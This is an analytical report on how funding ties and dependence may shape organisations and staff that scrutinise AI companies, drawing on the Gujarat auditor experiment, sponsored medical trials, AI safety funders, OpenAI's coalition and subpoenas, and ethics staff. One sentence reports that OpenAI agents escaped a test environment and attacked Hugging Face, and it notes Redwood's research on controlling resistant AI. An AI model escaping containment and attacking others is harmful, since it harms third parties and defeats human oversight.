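Some groups lost funding after criticising their donors. The coal company Peabody had often given money to the NAACP's St. Louis branch, but stopped after the branch spoke against fossil fuel interests in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the branch, Peabody told the branch's president that "we only give money to our friends". The tobacco company Philip Morris stopped funding the Young Women's Christian Association after it signed a public letter critical of tobacco marketing.

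These cases are evidence that company money comes with conditions, but also that it doesn't always silence people. They also show how companies can keep selecting which groups they fund after a grant begins, by dropping those that criticise them.

The 1994 budget of the oil company Mobil's charitable foundation shows both processes from the donor's side. It listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most grants. It justified $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda partly on the grounds that a scientist's findings there were generally "quite supportive of oil industry activities", so Mobil was paying for work it already liked. The entry for the National Safety Council, which had a Mobil employee on its board, recorded that Mobil had got the board to pass a resolution against requiring alternative fuels until studies had shown that they reduced risks to health and safety. Here Mobil claimed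 to have changed the organisation's position, although it might have done so through argument or its employee's seat on the board as much as through money.

These cases don't show how often funding changes a group's position, because reporters look for reversals and are less likely to cover a charity that takes a grant and carries on as before. Surveys of who takes industry money count recipients whether or not their positions changed. One survey found 95 national public health organisations that received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo between 2011 and 2015, but Bertrand and colleagues note that it did not examine whether the money affected their public positions.

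### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can learn more about cause and effect when they control the funding arrangement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment of this kind, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to both the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. In practice, a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than it usually cost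 to take and analyse the samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers chose about half at random for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The factory | A central fund |
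| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Extra pay for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the usual arrangement, without warning the auditors. They could then compare what the auditors had reported with what the engineers measured.

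Under the usual arrangement, the auditors greatly understated pollution. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors put about 85% of readings within the limits, compared with about 56% for the engineers. Under the new arrangement, this gap fell from 29 percentage points to about 5.

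Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new arrangement than at one under the old. So more honest firms signing up for the new arrangement can't explain the improvement. The result also suggests that a good reputation or sincere staff may not protect an auditor's work from a bad arrangement.

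The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so some false reports made factories look dirtier than they were. An auditor who never took a sample could write down a figure just under the limit for clean and dirty factories alike. Some of the false reporting therefore probably came from fees too low to pay for the work, as well as from a wish to please the client.

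About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower under the new arrangement. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's focus on extreme violations, which meant that accurate reports gave the worst polluters much more reason to change than other factories. When the regulator's inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the factory received a closure notice or lost its electricity or water in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

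The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from stopping factories from paying their auditors. The researchers argue that the parts depend on each other. If fees rise but nobody checks the readings, for instance, auditors can keep the extra money and go on making up figures. In the second year, the auditors' pollution readings under the new arrangement jumped just as the bonuses for accuracy began. The researchers had not introduced the bonuses at random, so something else could have caused the jump. But if the bonuses did cause it, part of the gain in honesty did not come from changing who paid the auditors, because the central fund had been paying them since the first year.

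About three in ten factories in each group submitted no audit in a given year, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for this. Two years may also be too short to judge the new arrangement, because the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Sponsored trials in medicine

A scientist who tests a drug with its manufacturer's money is in a similar position to an evaluator who tests a model with a developer's support. Medical researchers have studied the effects of industry funding for decades, helped by most published trials naming their funders. Cochrane, known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, reviewed this research in 2017. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, and its results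 were much the same as those of earlier reviews.

*How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier Cochrane review of 48 papers. In that review, industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a drug or device worked and to conclude that it was beneficial, and less likely to find harms.

The link between sponsorship and favourable results is well established, but much of it could exist without any scientist distorting a conclusion. A company has good reason to pay for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones and to abandon the rest. It can also choose research questions that are likely to favour its product. In both cases the scientists could report exactly what they found, and doctors would still see a favourable set of results. AI evaluators could face the same problem if companies decided which models the evaluators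 tested and for which dangers.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Outside funders may have made the research more independent, but they may also have preferred to support trials with less certain outcomes. The comparison leaves out trials with no industry money, so it can't show how often those favoured the product.

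Not every study finds a link. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients and found no significant connection between who funded a trial and its overall conclusion.

| Funding | Trials | Positive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Other declared source | 11 | 7 (64%) |
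| None declared or unclear | 16 | 10 (63%) |

The difference was in the direction critics would expect, but the independent group had only 11 trials, so the difference could easily have been due to chance and is weak evidence for either side. If two more of those trials had reached a positive conclusion, the independent group would have had the higher rate.

### Researchers who need the industry's tools

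In AI research, scientists can rely on companies without taking their money. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on natural language processing. In 50 of these papers, every author worked at a university or government institute, and 43 of those 50 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning a model already trained on a large body of data. Companies had made nearly all such models. Training a fairly modest one could cost more than $1.3 million, which most university departments could not afford.

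This fits the theory of resource dependence, but Aitken and colleagues say they have not proved corporate capture. They think capture is very hard to distinguish from mutually beneficial collaboration without evidence of what the companies intended or what the researchers would have done without them. They also cite research that found that academics with industry funding published more and that the funding let them study newer and more interesting questions.

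Digital rights groups resemble AI watchdogs more closely than most of the organisations in these studies do. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Goldenfein and Mann for the claim that industry funding of such groups can lead to public interests being misrepresented. The claim does not establish how often this happens.

### How strong the evidence is, and what carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment gives the best evidence of cause because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random and checked the reports against independent measurements. However, it tested several changes together. The study of federal comments comes next because it followed the same organisations before and after a grant, though companies still chose whom to fund. The medical studies cover far more cases but are less able to separate a sponsor's influence from its choice of what to test. A documented case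 such as the Florida one can be convincing about one organisation but reveal little about others. Counts of who receives industry money come last because they don't measure any effect.

These studies make it likely that industry money affects which groups speak and which questions they study. The evidence that it changes independent organisations' conclusions is weaker, except in arrangements like Gujarat's, where auditors competed for business from the factories they judged. This is a reason to look at which AI watchdogs grow, as well as what each one says.

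AI evaluators may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors because their staff worry about the technology and they receive funding from foundations. Bertrand and colleagues also found signs that grants less easily persuaded research or policy nonprofits to comment, though the statistical support was marginal at best. But an evaluator that loses access to a leading developer's models has only a handful of other developers to turn to, while a Gujarat auditor who lost a client could look for another among hundreds of factories.

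False reports are also harder to detect in AI. In Gujarat, each pollutant had a legal limit, and a second team could repeat a reading within a couple of weeks. Many dangers of AI have no agreed limit, and a second team would need the company's permission to test the same unreleased model. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund borrow one part of the Gujarat reform, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that part to work well without repeat tests.

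All this evidence concerns money, fees or tools from the industry itself, but many AI watchdogs depend on foundations. A foundation with no stake in an AI company may still prefer moderate groups, as outside donors seem to have done in Haines's study of civil rights organisations. Donations from people who own shares in an AI company fall between these two cases. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace similar gifts from executives, so their study can't show whether such donations have more or less influence than company grants.

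The factories in Gujarat cleaned up after accurate reports reached a regulator that could cut off their electricity. An AI evaluator could be completely independent and publish all its findings, but a company might still release the model unchanged if no one had the authority to stop it.

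## Who pays for the organisations that watch AI companies

Much of the money for AI safety work outside the companies comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give away their fortune through Good Ventures, a foundation that takes advice from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the couple have owned part of a company that their grantees examine. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and its founders and staff could now become larger donors than Moskovitz and Tuna.

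### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledges that the organisation and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, but gives no percentage. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety.

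Coefficient's AI budget may since have outgrown that. Its staff wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work in 2026. If all other donors gave as much that year as the whole field received in 2024, Coefficient's share would be between 57% and 69%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable total for the other donors.

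Even the $1 billion is uncertain. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said it will give away about $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That half and the $1 billion would together leave almost nothing for Coefficient's other causes, such as farm animals, so at least one of the figures is probably imprecise.

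*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, estimates Coefficient's share at 30–40%, based on about $336 million in AI safety grants since 2017. But the article later gives the same figure as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011, which cannot be right. An Associated Press report carried by KSL puts that total at more than $8 billion since 2014. Field-wide totals can also count the same money twice because funders give to one another, a problem that *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, points out in its own tables. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes it on to an evaluator, adding up both grants gives $20 million.

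Coefficient says it wants more donors in the field, partly to correct its own blind spots. Many of its top grantees don't want to get most of their money from a single source. A group that wants Good Ventures to supply no more than half its budget must raise at least as much elsewhere as it accepts from the foundation. But Coefficient also advises many of the other donors, more than 20 individuals by October 2025. A group with ten donors could therefore still depend heavily on Coefficient's opinion of its work.

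Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They have not disclosed which nonprofit. The transfer removes a personal reason to protect Anthropic, but if the nonprofit funds the same causes they do, a higher share price will still mean more money for those causes.

### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI shares

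Shares in the two companies may yield far larger sums than any the field has received, although most of the money will probably go to other causes.

| Source | Amount | Who decides how to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion pledged | Each co-founder |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $75 billion | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion in shares in late 2025 | A board that shares all but one member with the company |

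Anthropic's co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. KSL's figure of $112 billion is based on the listing price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The pledge is a public promise, not a contract with any charity, and it names no recipients, so no charity could sue for the money.

Its value also moves with Anthropic's share price. A 10% fall would remove about $11 billion, at least 15 times what the whole AI safety field received in 2024. A nonprofit that hopes for some of this money therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even if no donor mentions it.

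Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money can have reached nonprofits yet. Some of it will go through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which donors recommend grants. Outsiders can usually see which groups such a charity has paid, but not which donor recommended the payment.

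The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new ‘public good’ fund* describes the Public Benefit Fund, which needed shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a nonprofit, and could be used, among other things, to soften AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. If the fund's managers also apply this rule to grantees, a group could not use the money to campaign for a binding law. The rule would then favour research groups over campaigners, even if nobody at Anthropic objected to what the campaigners say.

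The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, began with small grants to 208 organisations, averaging about $195,000 each, for work such as youth job training, AI literacy and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* explains that no rule obliges the foundation to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. A veterans' charity could comment on a rule that affects OpenAI, even though it publishes no findings about the company that it could soften. Many grantees of large American companies commented on federal rules in the study by Bertrand and colleagues.

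### METR's rule

METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) and donations made at their direction. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

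METR's rule on donations from AI company staff appears to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026, METR said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that it refused money from AI companies' executives and from people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR therefore seems to have stopped accepting staff donations just before they could have become very large.

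METR has not suffered financially so far. Its *Updates* reports roughly $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing that CNBC (2026) cites. The comparison probably exaggerates METR's growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

METR's rule leaves two links to the companies. It does not cover people who invest in the companies but work elsewhere, and METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of that fund's backers is Jaan Tallinn, who led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR also uses "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge. It does not publish what this would cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its research would stop if the companies began charging.

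### From contracts to shareholders

The most direct tie is a contract to do work for an AI company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, has done such work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists these projects but not their prices. Epoch says it tries to charge at least what industry consultants would, seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and discloses industry sponsorship.

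OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. In January 2025, Epoch acknowledged that an early contract had kept it from revealing this until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The contract restricted disclosure of the funding, not of Epoch's findings, but mathematicians who wrote problems for the test might have wanted to know who was paying for it.

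Epoch's list of donations suggests a greater dependence on Coefficient. Among donations of $70,000 or more with a stated amount, about $48 million of $50 million came from Coefficient, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch would therefore have more financial reason to avoid offending Coefficient than any AI company, unless its contracts with AI companies are worth far more than the rest of the page suggests. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that the shares will give it more money in the situations where its work matters most, but they also give it a small direct stake in the industry's success.

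Anthropic has now also agreed to pay an evaluator directly. The evaluator, Faculty, is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and its staff will work inside Anthropic. The auditors in the Gujarat experiment had similarly been paid by the factories they inspected. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

Donations from a company's staff are less directly tied to the company than its own donations. Public First Action is a campaign organisation that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two Anthropic researchers, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren, are among six people who gave directly to its super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising but must name their donors. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million and specified that none of it could be used to influence federal elections.

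Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* used that condition to show that anonymous donors had paid for part of the election work. The parent organisation, which need not name its donors, had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs, and Anthropic's gift could not be the source. Some of these donors may work at AI companies. The campaign asks for rules that would bind Anthropic, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's researchers are paying for silence. However, Anthropic supports some regulation too, so the campaign does not show what these donors would do about a candidate who wanted to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

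A donor may also hold shares in a company without working there. In November 2025, Coefficient granted $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that resist control. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two people from METR. TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations, so a crash could shrink the budget for audits while making them more necessary.

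Berger answers that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that governments are too slow to build safeguards themselves. The Redwood grant is a weak test of Anthropic's influence because the investigation concerned OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic would have had no reason to soften it.

### The coalition that OpenAI created

OpenAI went further in California and set up its own group. In 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about technology, co-sponsored a state bill to protect children who use AI. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed it, and the governor vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then prepared competing ballot measures, on which Californians would have voted directly.

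In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their separate ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. It would have required companies to identify young users and banned advertising aimed at them. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

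Other child safety groups objected. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined others in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected children too narrowly and limited families' ability to sue. By then the partners had put the vote on hold and turned to the state legislature. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which was meant to build support there, asked child safety groups around the country to endorse a list of policies.

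Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* summarises a San Francisco Standard investigation into what those groups knew. Lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition and OpenAI paid for it, but endorsers said they saw no sign of this when they agreed to support it. The blog of Mysterium VPN, a software seller, relays the same investigation and adds that emails to the groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". The coalition's homepage and list of members did not mention OpenAI. One organiser did not want to call the senders liars but found their emails "pretty misleading".

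At least two groups withdrew after they learned who was paying. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had already found out and refused to join. He said he did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children.

OpenAI's support for the ballot measure had been public since January, so the complaint is about its control of the coalition. Wilkins's title also goes too far, because the article gives no evidence that OpenAI paid the endorsing groups. OpenAI used the groups' reputations but gave them nothing they would lose by leaving, and some left. This is not co-optation as this report defines it.

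Common Sense Media is harder to judge. It opposed OpenAI and then worked with it, either because it had gained most of what it wanted or because it preferred a weaker law to an expensive contest. Comparing its original measure with the merged one line by line would show what it gave up, but not whether it could have won without the deal.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also put pressure on groups that took no money from it. In 2025 several nonprofits opposed its plan to restructure so that its business could operate more like an ordinary company. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition to California's attorney general, and Encode, a group that campaigns for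 AI regulation.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now owns a competitor. In many of them it asked about links to Musk, but it also appears to have asked for the name of every funder a group had ever had and all the group's documents on the restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said Encode had taken Musk's side in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said sending a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers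 held shares in its competitors.

The nonprofits called the demands far too broad and an attempt to intimidate them. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk funded the group. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces a statement in which Calvin recalls that the subpoena, which reached him at home one evening, also asked for his private communications about SB 53, California's AI transparency law. Tyler Johnston, founder of a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said his group had criticised Musk's AI company more harshly than OpenAI. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that he also said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

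O'Leary's question about competitors' shares is fair, and journalists ask much the same about Anthropic's donors. But a group could answer it without handing over its correspondence about a bill. The breadth of the demands is the nonprofits' best argument, whatever OpenAI intended, because a large company can afford the legal costs far more easily than a group with a few staff.

The subpoenas did not silence the groups that have spoken about them. Encode kept supporting SB 53, and Calvin waited to tell his story until the governor had signed the bill because he did not want to distract from it. But a small group that dropped a planned report because it had read about Johnston's insurance would probably not have announced it.

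### Signs of an effect

SaferAI is a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, and that SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranked first each time. The falling score is decent evidence that Tallinn's stake does not prevent SaferAI from criticising the company. Anthropic's top ranking could reflect his influence or its better practices, and comparing SaferAI's ratings with those of a group that has no such donor would help distinguish these explanations.

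Transformer, an AI policy publication, receives most of its money from Coefficient. In its March article, it still published an accusation against Coefficient by Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US. She said Coefficient denied her group money because doing so served Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might equally have judged her group ineffective. To test her claim, researchers would need to know why Coefficient rejects applicants and whether it funded groups with similar demands and better records.

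The same article predicted that PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would receive little of the money from sales of Anthropic shares. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, which would end Anthropic's business in its present form. In early 2026, MIRI received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together with its latest fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

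The gift shows that a donor who has invested in Anthropic will fund a direct challenge to it. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the announcement doesn't say whether the $10 million came from Anthropic shares or from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. The gift is also small compared with the $1 billion Coefficient expected to direct to AI work that year, so MIRI could grow quickly while the share of money going to groups like it shrank.

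One year of low revenue is almost no evidence that a donor has punished a group for its criticism, because large grants that cover several years produce such drops without any change in the donor's opinion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and Coefficient then gave it a $36.6 million grant in 2025.

The clearest evidence of a donor choosing between groups concerns party politics. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative groups that could do helpful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures, the donor it advises. It recommends these groups to other donors, which reduces the effect. The policy doesn't involve Anthropic, but it shows that a major donor's preferences can affect which groups grow, even when its advisers think well of their work.

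Rules on conflicts of interest would make these ties easier to judge. In March, according to Transformer, MIRI, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has said that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced grants at Coefficient, which he co-founded. It also claims that nothing exists to prevent such influence, but an outsider could hardly establish that without knowing Coefficient's internal rules.

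It is too early to test most of the predictions published in March about Anthropic money. One forecast was that METR's budget would lag behind those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic. METR's fundraising doesn't fit that forecast, but the forecast made an exception for an evaluator that found substantial money outside the industry, as METR has. Another forecast was that groups demanding binding limits would grow more slowly than the rest. Testing it requires yearly budgets for both kinds of group, and nobody has published a consistent set.

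Researchers would also need to know which donors are behind donor-advised funds, where Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares went, and which applicants the large funders turned down. Without this information, they could still start recording what each group says about Anthropic. Many of the company's staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so there is still time to do this before much of the staff's money arrives.

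## Whether safety staff still challenge their employers

Employees of AI companies depend on their employers more directly than any outside group does. A safety researcher may get a salary, shares and computing power from the company whose plans they are supposed to question, and most of their friends may work there. If these researchers still challenge their employers, that counts against the view that dependence quiets critics. If they don't, the job may have changed them, or the company may have hired people who already agreed with it.

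### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the usual terms for this choice. People dissatisfied with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain to try to improve it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and can give them more reason to speak up. Managers also listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could easily leave.

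Employees at an AI company might use voice by objecting to a release in a meeting, posting publicly, or signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues. Some also donate to campaigns for rules that would bind their employer. Employees might exit by moving quietly to a rival or by resigning publicly, which is also a form of voice.

When critics leave an organisation, the pressure on it to improve can weaken. Hirschman argued that Nigeria's railways lost their best critics when the customers who cared most about quality stopped using them, and that the railways did not improve. Likewise, an AI company that loses its ten unhappiest safety researchers may become easier to run without becoming safer.

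AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which can make it costly to leave or to criticise the company. The shares vest, meaning that employees come to own them in stages if they stay. Suppose a researcher has a grant worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years, except that none of it vests in the first six months. If she leaves after five months, she gives up all of it. If she leaves after two years, she keeps half and gives up the other $1 million. The shares she already owns also lose value if her criticism hurts the company.

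Confidentiality terms also make it harder to challenge an employer, because an employee may be unable to explain a danger without revealing something they promised to keep secret. Friendship can make it harder too. Kwak's point that people find it hard to hurt someone they know applies even more between colleagues than between regulators and bankers.

Belief in the company's mission may delay criticism and then make it more forceful. Hirschman observed that emigrants to the United States had given up a lot to get there, so they felt compelled to like it and put off admitting any doubts. When they could no longer suppress those doubts, they spoke out with unusual force to make the country live up to its image. Someone who gave up an academic career to join an AI company might behave in the same way, so years of silence don't prove co-optation. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa adds that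 people who cannot easily leave may be more likely to act together. Unvested shares could therefore keep critics at the company, where they can organise.

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, watched officials with doubts about the Vietnam War stay in their jobs while their objections lost force. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called this the "domestication of dissenters". When George Ball, an undersecretary of state, began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become their official devil's advocate. Ball made his case when asked, everyone felt they had heard the other side, and the war escalated. Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials gave way on one issue to keep their influence for the next, and could go on doing so indefinitely.

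The White House also used doubters for public relations. One of Thomson's colleagues, himself a doubter, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to critics and meeting delegations of angry clergymen and academics. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and tried unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI company could similarly send its most worried researcher to meet concerned legislators.

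Ball kept his opinion and continued to state it, so an observer who checked only his views or his words would have missed what happened to him. But Thomson acknowledged that matters might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Thomson's essay is one insider's memory of one government, so it doesn't show how often this happens to dissenters.

### Hiring, departure and change on the job

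A safety team can become less critical of its employer without anyone on it changing their mind. The company may hire people who are less worried, or the most worried may leave. Individual staff could have been co-opted only if their views changed on the job, and even then they may have been honestly persuaded.

Researchers could separate these by asking the same employees the same questions when they join and every year afterwards, including after they leave. The two best-known studies of ethics staff in technology companies did not follow people in this way. They are more useful for understanding what happens after somebody makes a challenge.

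For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people from well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most of the interviewees led some of their company's ethics work. The researchers also did fieldwork, including at meetings of such staff. Ben Green relied on this study in his critique of corporate ethics.

Nearly all the interviewees said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. But their responses to it had to suit an industry that trusted its own engineers' judgement, preferred technical solutions and measured success in the market. One research leader said that if an ethics system was a roadblock and added no value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to". Another hoped to start an "ethics race to the top". Anthropic, founded two years later, went on to use nearly the same phrase.

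Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the commitment to ethics was "at risk of being absorbed" into the industry's older commitments, but they did not say that this had already happened. They also noticed that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. This makes safety staff hard to judge from outside, because outsiders rarely learn which products they stopped.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked more closely at daily work. They spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in 2022, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study probably missed the people under the tightest restrictions. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

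Product teams usually welcomed the ethics staff, but the staff had no authority to insist on anything and met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Managers judged teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on users' engagement said his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone prove this. The company reorganised so often that he had three bosses in three months, and reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

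Some staff adapted their language. One, called Kate in the study, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This probably won her changes that lecturing would not have. This approach works less well when the right answer is not to build the product, and several interviewees described features for which the solution was not to use AI.

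Speaking more plainly carried risks. Another interviewee, Dave, had started his company's ethics work but left because he expected to become its whistleblower, without protection, if something went wrong. Interviewees also said the pressure was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Most of these people still wanted to challenge their employers, but the companies had left them with little power to do so. This suggests that when they failed to challenge them, the reason was more often weak authority than a change of mind. The same may not be true of safety researchers at the leading AI companies, many of whom help to build the models and could find work at a rival within weeks. If Hirschman was right that being able to leave strengthens a complaint, theirs should carry more weight.

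### Google and OpenAI before 2026

In December 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

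*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) presented Gebru as typical of the staff Metcalf and colleagues had studied. Green uses both departures to illustrate the limits of corporate ethics, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk they ran. Despite Google's efforts to stop the criticism, the paper appeared in 2021 and probably reached far more readers than it would have otherwise. But ethics staff at other companies had learned that criticising their employers was risky.

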